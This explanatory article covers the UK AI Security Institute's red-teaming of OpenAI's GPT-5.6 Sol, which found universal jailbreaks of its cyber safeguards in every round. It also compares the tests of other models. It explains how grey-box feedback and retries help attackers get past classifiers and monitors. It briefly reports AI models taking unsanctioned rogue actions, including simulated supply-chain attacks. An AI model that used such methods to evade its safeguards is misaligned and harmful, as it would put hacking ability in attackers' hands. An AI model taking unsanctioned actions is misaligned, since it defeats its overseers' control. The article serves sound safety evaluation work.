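# The UK AI Security Institute's Universal Jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026)

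## GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI Security Institute and the meaning of a universal jailbreak

GPT-5.6 Sol is an artificial intelligence model that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 9 July 2026. Before the release, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, tried to break the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for hacking. They succeeded in every round of testing, finding "universal jailbreaks", methods that work across many different forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, made these results public. A month earlier, the US government had placed Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, under export controls in response to a jailbreak. Export controls are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

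### The GPT-5.6 models

GPT-5.6 is a family of three language models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, introduced the naming scheme, in which the number marks the generation and the names mark levels of capability that OpenAI can update separately. OpenAI charges developers $30 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Sol generates, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna. By late September, the AI Security Institute was publishing tests of a successor, GPT-6 Astra.

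The abilities at issue in the jailbreaks show up mostly in agentic tasks rather than conversation. In these tasks, a model works over many steps, uses tools and reacts to the results. For example, a programmer can give Sol a large codebase with a bug in it. Sol searches the files, runs the program, guesses the cause, makes a change and runs the program again. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, Sol kept searching for security flaws for several days.

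A system card is the report on safety and capabilities that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers topics ranging from medical advice to the risk that the model deletes a user's files, and OpenAI has continued to amend it, with one addition dated 3 August. When reading the AISI finding, it helps to know that the developer writes the card, including the summaries of what outside testers found. The card is also abridged. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and leaves out of the public version whatever might help an attacker.

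### The AI Security Institute

The institute dates from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Until then, only the companies that built advanced models had tested them for safety. In the UK government's press release closing the summit, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". The government presented the new body to Parliament the same month in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers turned its work further towards crime and national security. Ministers told Parliament at the time that the institute would test open and closed models from any country.

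The AI Security Institute is a UK government research organisation, but official sources differ on which department it belongs to. Its own website places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while its page on GOV.UK, the government's main website, places it in the Cabinet Office.

The Institute's access to unreleased models depends on companies' promises. At Bletchley, ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on a joint position with ten national governments and the European Union, which the chair set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that powerful models should be tested before and after release, and that governments had a role in ensuring outside testing took place. The text sets no deadline or penalty and gives no government the right to hold a model back. *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune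 article written with Emily Forlini, describes the laboratories' commitment to allow the testing as voluntary.

In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a bill to make the testing agreements legally binding on the leading developers and give the institute independence from its department (Tech Monitor), but the government did not introduce it. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark restated the government's view that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's programme of new laws, again contained no separate AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

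AISI cannot stop a release. According to a paper on its founding among the UK Parliament's committee documents, the institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". The effect was visible in April 2026 with GPT-5.5, the model before Sol. AISI's testers broke its safeguards, OpenAI made changes, and the model went on sale although AISI had been unable to check that the final version's safeguards held. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that such testing has limited effect while companies have no obligation to act on the results. He said that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and did not claim that it was.

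Companies give AISI access partly because they get skilled attackers who report what they find. Xander Davies, whose team at the institute specialises in breaking safeguards, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had found and reported attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on a set of Anthropic's filters, and had helped to fix the weaknesses. The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts work with the two institutes among the ordinary ways developers look for weaknesses before a launch. Security specialists call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find out where it fails.

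AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several ways. It measured how well the model could hack, and looked for signs that it would sabotage safety research and for ways it might escape monitoring. Separately, it attacked the model's safeguards. The danger to the public depends both on how well the model can hack and on whether people who should not have that ability can get past the safeguards to use it.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

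A modern phone's operating system keeps apps separate, so that a torch app cannot read the messages in a banking app. Suppose a programming mistake in the operating system lets one app reach another's data under some unusual condition. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden. A malicious torch app that brings about the unusual condition and copies the bank messages contains an exploit. If the people who could fix the operating system do not know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. Once they find out, they can write a patch, but each phone remains open to attack until its owner installs it.

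Irregular, a security company that evaluated Sol, used it to look for flaws like this in current off-the-shelf software and hardware. According to OpenAI, the zero-days Sol found included one in a common mobile operating system that let a malicious app read other apps' private data. Another, in a widely used database system, let people with read-only permission change or delete data.

Up to this point, a defender and an attacker would have done the same work. Both need to read the code, notice the odd condition and confirm that it defeats the protection. The defender then reports the flaw and helps to fix it, while the attacker keeps it secret. Even writing the exploit has legitimate uses, because a software maker with hundreds of reported bugs wants proof of which ones are serious. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *GPT-5.6* that a model does much of the same work for a defensive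 request as for an offensive one. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty when it warned customers that its safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, since defensive and offensive work can look alike at first.

A developer therefore cannot simply forbid the topic. OpenAI lets ordinary users ask Sol for security lessons, help with debugging, and help looking for flaws in code as long as a person leads the search. It prohibits the development and indiscriminate release of advanced malware. It also prohibits long, largely autonomous searches for vulnerabilities combined with chains of exploits against other people's live systems. Permitted and prohibited uses differ mostly in scale, autonomy and choice of target, and a single message often reveals none of these. Vetted security professionals can apply for a less restricted version through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme.

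OpenAI argues that wide access helps defenders more than attackers because Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. The company adds that this advantage may shrink. The argument also depends on defenders installing patches before attackers find the same flaws, which nothing about the model guarantees.

OpenAI grades such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules that ties capability levels to safeguards. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is rated Critical, the next level up, if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems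 without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High. In OpenAI's own tests against widely used, well-protected software, Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A model's safeguards are the measures that limit its misuse. OpenAI trains Sol to refuse prohibited requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller models that flag risky text or risky activity inside the model, so that another system can check the answer and withhold it. OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts, can ban them, and reserves the most sensitive functions for vetted users. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help that these safeguards should block. Jailbreaking Sol takes more than getting the model to answer, because a classifier may still flag the answer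 before it reaches the user.

Most jailbreaks are limited. Somebody phrases a question in an unusual way and the model explains a hacking technique that it would normally decline to discuss. The explanation may be wrong or already in a textbook, and the model may well refuse the next question. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Davies focuses instead on harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model, and likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate and harmful information. In hacking, the two definitions tend to coincide because a long attack consists of many different requests.

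The word "universal" is slightly misleading, because a universal jailbreak can still fail. OpenAI's private outside testers could count an attack as universal once it had drawn forbidden output on multiple test examples. OpenAI treated that as a first filter before trying the attack on longer hacking tasks. Universal jailbreaks can therefore differ a good deal in how dangerous they are.

Endurance matters because OpenAI estimates that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, as the model tries something, reads the result and tries again. If every turn needed its own trick, the company argues, the model would perform worse and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. Whether that holds depends on what happens after a block. If a trick gets past the safeguards 90% of the time and a single block ruins the whole attempt, the chance of finishing a 100-step task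 is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. But if the attacker can simply repeat a blocked step, the same task takes only about 111 tries on average. An unreliable trick may therefore be good enough for an attacker who can keep retrying, but it is much less useful if blocked requests lead to a review of the account and then a ban.

A universal jailbreak spares the attacker most of this trouble. Once someone has worked it out, it can be used throughout a task or passed to people who could never have devised it. Its usefulness also depends on how much of the model's skill survives, because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. OpenAI tests attacks for both properties by running them on CyberGym, a collection of security tasks, and comparing the results with those of the same model working normally.

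No developer promises that its models have no such jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some, and says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Given this, a universal jailbreak in Sol is unsurprising. The important questions are how long skilled people took to develop it, what help they had, and how capable the model remained once jailbroken.

### Timeline, April to July 2026

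- **30 April:** AISI publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. Its testers had also developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, as recounted in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.
- **12 June:** The US government imposes export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the model on which Anthropic based it. Anthropic disables both for all users, according to Kahn.
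- **26 June:** OpenAI opens a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns after the government lifts its restrictions, a decision covered in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter.
- **9 July:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public and publishes the system card with AISI's finding.
- **10 July:** Fortune publishes the article by Kahn and Forlini, who compare the jailbreaks of Sol with the one that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5.

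## What the institute's testers found and what was published

OpenAI published AISI's finding in seven sentences on page 77 of an 80-page system card. The sentences cover the rounds of testing, the testers' access, the jailbreaks, the repairs and a promise of further tests. AISI supplied the results, but journalists who quote the institute on these jailbreaks are mostly quoting OpenAI's account of the institute's work. The closest thing to a public statement from a tester is a short post on X by AISI's Xander Davies.

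### Attack and repair

AISI's researchers reported the jailbreaks they found, OpenAI changed the system in response, and the researchers attacked it again. In every round before the card's publication, they found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests.

AISI's testers broke Sol's safeguards again after OpenAI had seen their earlier attacks and responded to them. This matters more than any single success, because a single jailbreak might have come from an oversight, and fixing it might have left OpenAI with sound safeguards.

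It is still unclear how many weaknesses there were. If Sol had only six universal jailbreaks, fixing each one as it was found would soon leave none, and each round would take the testers longer than the last. If it had thousands, fixing six would make no noticeable difference. AISI could truthfully report several successful rounds in either case. The time each round took would help distinguish them, but OpenAI did not publish those times. AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that its testers did not think the jailbreaks were running out.

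One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, however the testers found it, though even a month of failed attempts would not have proved them secure. The result doesn't show how common jailbreaks are, how hard it would be for a stranger to find one, or whether a criminal already has. It also doesn't show how Sol compares with other models. In his December 2025 talk, Davies reported a 100% success rate across the systems his team had attacked, so one would expect the team to report success whether a model was well or badly defended.

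Davies compares safeguards by how long they take to break. In the same talk, he described models for which that time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. OpenAI wrote that AISI's jailbreaks for Sol were "often developed within hours", which implies that some took longer. This is a poor result if OpenAI wants finding a jailbreak to take considerable time and effort, unless the testers were fast mainly because they had information that real attackers lack.

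### What the jailbroken model could do

Some of the jailbreaks let Sol complete long agentic tasks. OpenAI's examples are vulnerability discovery and exploit development. The company's safeguards are mainly meant to prevent this kind of help.

OpenAI also wrote that the jailbreaks "appeared to preserve" Sol's capabilities on public benchmarks of offensive hacking, which are standard sets of scored tasks. That statement fits two ways AISI could have run the comparison. Suppose Sol solves 80 of 100 tasks with no safeguards and no jailbreak. If it still solved 80 with the jailbreak added and the safeguards off, the jailbreak would not have impaired the model. The same score with the safeguards on would also mean that the filters hardly ever interrupted a long task, which would be much worse for OpenAI.

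Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their tasks and solutions can end up in a model's training data. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about Sol's successor, gives this as the reason the company built a private test from recently disclosed vulnerabilities. A model that has partly memorized a solution might reproduce it even if a jailbreak had damaged its ability to work on an unfamiliar program. The preserved scores are therefore weaker evidence about new targets than about the benchmark tasks.

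Press coverage went further than the card. Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s latest AI model likely has similar cyber vulnerabilities*, wrote for Fortune that users of the jailbroken model could get it to find flaws and "autonomously hack into systems". Developing an exploit is only part of hacking into a system. An intruder also has to reach the target, run the exploit, move through the network and usually avoid notice. OpenAI did not report that AISI had got the jailbroken Sol to do all of this. Elsewhere in the card, it stated that Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against well-protected targets in its tests. The Fortune phrase may well be accurate for poorly protected targets, where OpenAI describes large gains, but that is an inference from Sol's general abilities and not a finding AISI is on record as making.

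The article's headline also attributes to the British agency the claim that Sol's weaknesses are probably similar to those of Anthropic's Fable 5. The reporters made that comparison themselves, based on the descriptions of the two jailbreaks. The published finding does not mention Fable.

### Grey-box access

AISI had grey-box access, which OpenAI called extensive. This is more than black-box access, where testers see only a system's inputs and outputs, as a customer does, but less than white-box access, where they can inspect everything, including the model's internal settings.

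The safety monitor, which checks what the classifiers flag, is a language model that reasons in writing about whether the material breaks OpenAI's rules. AISI's testers could read that reasoning, so they could see why the monitor had blocked a request or let it through.

The testers also had the exact wording of the policy, while the public knows only the outline. A tester with the full text can see much more precisely where OpenAI drew the line and which cases its drafters had in mind.

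The testers also saw the classifiers' labels in real time, so they knew how the safeguards had classified each attempt. An ordinary user sees only an answer, a refusal or an answer that breaks off, and has to guess the cause.

Feedback of this kind can greatly shorten a search. A combination lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 settings, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough. Attacking a language model's safeguards is much messier, and the gain might be nearer to twofold than to the lock's 250-fold, but nobody has published a measurement for Sol.

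Davies doubts that the access was decisive. In the post that Forlini and Kahn quote, he wrote that the jailbreaks "are still findable without this access, just slower", and added that how much slower was an open question. His team found the jailbreaks, so his opinion deserves weight, but it is a prediction that no published experiment has tested. AISI could test it by giving a second team only ordinary accounts and timing both teams.

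OpenAI agrees that inside information makes jailbreaks easier to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own testers, who had similar information about that later model, had a significant advantage over testers working from the model's responses alone. OpenAI did not quantify the advantage.

The purpose of the exercise explains why the figure is missing. OpenAI gives trusted testers extra access so that they can find weaknesses quickly and OpenAI can fix them. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but a poor way to estimate how long it would resist attackers without that access, because the testers skip the work that would take those attackers longest.

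Inside information helps people find a jailbreak, but they may not need it to use one. If AISI's methods worked without continued feedback, anyone who obtained one could have used it from an ordinary account until OpenAI blocked it. OpenAI does not report whether AISI tried this. An outsider working from scratch would also risk a ban, which may not have been a concern for AISI. But outsiders far outnumber AISI's testers and have no launch date to meet.

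OpenAI gave the monitor's reasoning and the live labels to four private red-teaming organisations as well as AISI, although Forlini and Kahn called AISI's access "exclusive". OpenAI mentions access to the exact policy wording only in its description of what AISI received.

### The repairs and the released version

OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. Engineers need to reproduce an attack, which means making it succeed in-house, before they can tell whether a change stops it. Mitigating an attack can mean anything from blocking it completely to making it less reliable. OpenAI did not say in that sentence whether its work had succeeded, but it stated that it had mitigated all of the private organisations' findings before launch. The difference may be an accident of drafting.

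OpenAI did not specify the mitigations, as Forlini and Kahn noted, and there are good reasons not to publish details that attackers could use. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist at the security company AISLE and a former researcher at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, told them that patching stops particular attacks but does not stop the whole category. He thought Sol very probably still had many undiscovered jailbreaks. When Fortune asked OpenAI about the finding, the company referred to its launch post, in which it accepts that people will discover new jailbreaks and promises to fix them quickly.

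In the card, OpenAI also commits to more work with AISI, including further tests of Sol, but no results of such tests have appeared. OpenAI amended other parts of the card in the weeks after launch, but the AISI passage was unchanged on 25 August. AISI has not published its own report either. As of 25 November 2026, its list of posts included an April evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities and a September study of GPT-6 Astra, but nothing about its attacks on Sol's safeguards. A July post on testing AI companies' monitors is about the systems that developers use internally, not Sol's safeguards. AISI may have given OpenAI or ministers a fuller account in private. Its spokesperson told Fortune only that the institute does not comment on companies' decisions to release particular models.

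Several later documents look at first like retests:

- AISI included Sol in a routine cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported that the institute had disabled the filters against misuse, so the exercise could not show whether the released safeguards held.
- AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) includes comparisons with Sol, but the subject is what the models do without permission, and AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to observe it.
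- OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) accompanied a new version of Sol for ChatGPT on 6 August. OpenAI kept the July safeguards for it and reported no new attack on them by AISI.

The best evidence about the repairs comes from Astra. Before releasing that model, OpenAI tried earlier jailbreaks on it and reported that known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying exploit on one benchmark. In a post two days earlier, OpenAI had said it aimed to keep all jailbreaks from previous testing periods covered, which should include AISI's. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, on a model with stronger training against jailbreaks, so the results are encouraging about Astra but don't show whether the July version of Sol was repaired.

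### The cards of June and July

OpenAI published one system card for the preview of GPT-5.6 and another for the public release. It published the first, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), on 26 June, when a small group of partners received the models, and promised in it to update the card for the general release. The chapter on safeguards has no section on AISI or the private red-teamers. Readers learned from the introduction that external testers had looked for gaps, but not what they had found.

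It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew of AISI's results at that point. The private organisations started work on 3 June, 23 days before the preview card, but OpenAI gives no dates for AISI. The institute may have broken the safeguards before the preview, with the results left out until the rounds were further along, or it may have done most of the work in the 13 days between the two cards. The order matters for judging the preview, because OpenAI had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for that period.

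The July card adds an item near the top about a more conservative approach to "adaptive attacks", which change in response to the defences. OpenAI now reports that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, with some drawbacks for legitimate users. One would expect such a change after a run of successful jailbreaks, but OpenAI does not link it to AISI.

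It also narrowed a claim about what current models can do. In June, the passage on cyber safety training described models as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. By July, the second half of that comparison had become "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". A model could fit the new wording and still be good at exploiting weaker systems, or at doing so with human help. OpenAI left the older, broader wording in the introduction and gave no reason for the edit.

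The monitoring system's score on OpenAI's own test set hardly changed, with 81.6% of the high-risk cyber examples caught in June and 80.6% in July. These scores don't show whether the repairs worked, because the set consists of difficult conversations from several sources, and a fix for one particular jailbreak might not affect the score.

### Gaps in the record

A reader trying to judge how serious AISI's finding is would want several facts that neither organisation has published:

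- How many rounds there were, when they took place, and which version of the system AISI attacked in each.
- How many jailbreaks AISI found, and whether they were separate discoveries or variations on one idea.
- The hours spent on each, with the size of the team. Six hours for one person is a different result from six hours for ten.
- Success rates: the share of prohibited requests on which each jailbreak worked, and how often a long task broke down part-way.
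- The names of the benchmarks and Sol's scores on them with and without a jailbreak.
- Whether OpenAI's account reviews and bans applied to the testers.
- Any test by AISI of the final configuration, the one that the public received on 9 July.

Some of this would have been easy to supply. In the same chapter of the card, OpenAI published success rates before and after repairs for an attack of its own. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 were also more specific. Besides the six hours, The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, and that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final safeguards. There is no such statement about Sol's final safeguards, not even to explain why a check did not happen.

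Security concerns explain only some of what was left unpublished. Descriptions of the jailbreaks would help attackers, and detailed success rates might help them choose where to begin, but the number of rounds, the hours spent and the dates would be of little use.

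## Universal jailbreaks in models tested before and after

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had attacked, and in April 2026 it found one in GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor. But it had only partial success against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and private firms that attacked two models released in September found no universal jailbreak that met the developers' criteria.

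### The record up to December 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems. Under the universal jailbreaks it describes, the models gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as they would have without safeguards.

Davies's figures of ten minutes and seven hours match those for two unnamed models in that report, released six months apart. Both attacks were meant to get help with misusing biology. An attack that was already public worked on the older model, which then complied with 98% of harmful requests. The newer model required a new attack, after which it complied with 89%. AISI expected a novice to need far longer. It also warned that compliance is an imperfect measure of danger, because a model can comply and still give a wrong answer.

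Biology was one of the best-defended subjects. For one model, AISI needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests and ten minutes to find one for another kind of request. AISI's explanation, which also applies to hacking, is that developers can block a subject more easily if it has few innocent uses. For the same kind of request, one company's safeguards took roughly ten times as long to break as another's.

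More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models using attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often the attacks succeeded. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Sol's greater capability was therefore no reason to expect it to resist attacks better than GPT-5.5.

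Strong defences on the most capable models can delay easy, widespread misuse, giving defenders time to prepare. AISI did not conclude that breakable safeguards are useless.

This record is now a year old. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique may reduce the expert time an attack requires. The tests that followed also focused mainly on hacking, where an attacker wants the model to carry out a long task as well as answer questions.

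### Hacking tests of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 produce prohibited content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

The significance of a 100% success rate depends on the number and variety of the requests. OpenAI chose the requests, and the press accounts don't say how many there were or how much they varied. Success on 20 similar requests would be much weaker evidence than success on 500 different ones. Getting prohibited content during an agentic task is also a less demanding test than getting the model to finish the task, as some of the Sol jailbreaks did.

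AISI never verified OpenAI's repairs because of a configuration problem, which The Decoder reported was in the deployed version. The test therefore does not show whether the repairs worked. The repeated rounds against Sol were more informative about the effect of repairs.

OpenAI wrote in September that it had significantly strengthened the protections around GPT-5.6, partly by covering universal jailbreaks that its own automated attacks had found. The time AISI took to find universal jailbreaks does not show a clear improvement over GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI described the time for Sol as "within hours", which could mean three hours or twenty. AISI's testers had also already jailbroken GPT-5.5, so they may have had a better idea of where to start.

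Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. AISI measured Mythos 5's hacking ability, but testing cyber safeguards only makes sense for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models quotes AISI's interim findings on the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

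Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions on topics like finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, and were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model on 9 June.

Whether this counts as a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic requires a method that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once, and AISI did not report one. OpenAI requires success across many different requests, which AISI's first jailbreak may have achieved.

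Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The attackers got a forbidden answer after a few hours, but after more than two days they had still not gotten the model to reliably complete a long hacking task. Anthropic's conclusion that its safeguards are "extremely difficult" to break is much easier to defend if breaking them means reliably completing such a task.

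AISI specifically warned against using its times to infer that Fable 5 was better protected than GPT-5.5 or Sol, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. If AISI attacked Sol after Fable 5, its testers could have reused what they had learned, which would have made Sol look weaker. AISI's list of posts contained no final result for Fable 5 as of 25 November.

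### Tests of the September models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, reports a longer attack by Trajectory Labs, a private firm that spent roughly 74 hours on the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The firm found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

It did report 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allowed the help Fable 5.1 had given in each case. Four of the sessions still ended in a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but Anthropic was judging its own model against its own policy. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon.

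OpenAI had four private organisations attack GPT-6 Astra. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, whereas Sol's private testers had found weaknesses that OpenAI needed to fix. This suggests that Astra was harder to break, but the test conditions differed. OpenAI says Astra's testers received feedback on blocking decisions, but does not say whether they could read the monitor's written reasoning, as Sol's testers could. OpenAI also used a different benchmark to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

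OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added mitigations and kept testing them. The private firms' result therefore does not mean that Astra had no jailbreaks when they tested it.

Astra itself was also better than Sol at refusing jailbreaks. With the surrounding filters switched off, it refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol because OpenAI had designed the attacks to work on earlier models. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra could not have learned to recognise that model's attacks in training.

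Neither company's account of these jailbreak tests mentions AISI. As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts also included no test of the safeguards on Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The apparent change from safeguards that testers always broke to ones that withstood testing therefore coincides with a change of testers, and AISI might have broken the September models' safeguards too.

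The main results, including Sol's, are as follows:

| Model | Test date | Testers | Domain | Access | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed older model | 2024–25 | AISI | Biology | Not stated | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak; 98% compliance |
| Unnamed newer model | 2024–25 | AISI | Biology | Not stated | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak; 89% compliance |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Not stated in press accounts | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak; worked on every request supplied; final fix unverified |
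| Fable 5 | June 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Final launch safeguards; inside information not stated | A few hours, then about 2 days | Answers to single questions, then parts of long tasks; no reliable completion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Extensive grey-box | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round; some allowed long tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | By September 2026 | Trajectory Labs | Hacking | Not stated | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |
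| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | Four private organisations | Hacking and biology | Grey-box | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

### Why hours are a poor common measure

The time needed to break a model depends partly on which attacks are already known. The older model in AISI's biology comparison took ten minutes to break because somebody had published an attack that worked on it. If that attack had stayed secret, the same safeguards might have lasted for hours. A new attack might also take seven hours to develop and then break the next model in minutes, even if that model's safeguards are no worse.

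Inside access also varies between tests by the same team. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company provided versions of its models with certain guardrails removed and selectively disabled some protections so that the testers could examine others. OpenAI does not mention either arrangement in its account of the Sol jailbreaks. Studying one layer at a time for six hours is different from attacking the whole system for that long.

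Developers also forbid different things. Anthropic planned to block a broad range of professional security work on Fable 5, including penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's system with permission. OpenAI's rules for ordinary Sol users were looser, so an answer that counted as a jailbreak of Fable 5 might have been permitted on Sol. Stricter rules can make a model look easier to jailbreak because more kinds of answers count as jailbreaks.

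Anthropic later relaxed its own restrictions by letting all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, a use that Fable 5 blocked more often. A tester could therefore get the same answer from both models and count it as a jailbreak only for Fable 5.

Automation complicates the count further, because neither computing hours nor running time converts into hours of expert work. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the attacking models. That would take about eight days on 1,000 chips and less than one day on 10,000. The number of attempts in a public contest doesn't convert into expert hours either. The security company Gray Swan had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June in a contest against safeguards similar to Fable 5's.

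Trajectory Labs' team failed to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in 74 hours, so it would have needed longer, if it could find one at all. This doesn't show that AISI would have needed that long, or that the model is 12 times as secure as GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's severity scale separately rates how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak over existing tools, how many different hacking tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The time testers need to find a jailbreak bears mainly on how easily an attacker can obtain it, and even there it can mislead, since a jailbreak that took a week to find is easy to obtain once somebody publishes it.

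Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for its models Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. As an example of a critical jailbreak, it described a universal one that is easy to find and weaponise, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. AISI's partial success against Fable 5 does not contradict Anthropic's report. On 24 July 2026, an independent researcher claimed to have a jailbreak for all leading models, but no one could rank that claim alongside AISI's findings without evidence on the same four questions. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

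## OpenAI's safeguards and its own tests of them

A hacking request to Sol has to get past several safeguards before the user sees an answer. OpenAI tested some of them separately and got very different results for plain requests and jailbreaks. Sol itself refuses most plain requests for forbidden help. But its refusals seem to have done almost nothing to stop the best jailbreak OpenAI found, so stopping it depended on the filters around the model.

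### The path of a request

OpenAI forbids ordinary users from asking Sol, for example, to search a company's live servers for flaws and combine them into a working attack. It trained Sol to refuse such requests even when users disguise their purpose. On OpenAI's test of these refusals, Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 for requests taken from real use, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5, and 0.998 for artificial ones, up from 0.975. The version of Sol that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August scored higher on real requests (0.999) and slightly lower on artificial ones (0.982).

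OpenAI also tested Sol without the full set of filters, against attackers who adapt their approach during a conversation. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI called these results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test, but they suggest that Sol had become better at refusing plain requests without becoming much better at resisting jailbreaks.

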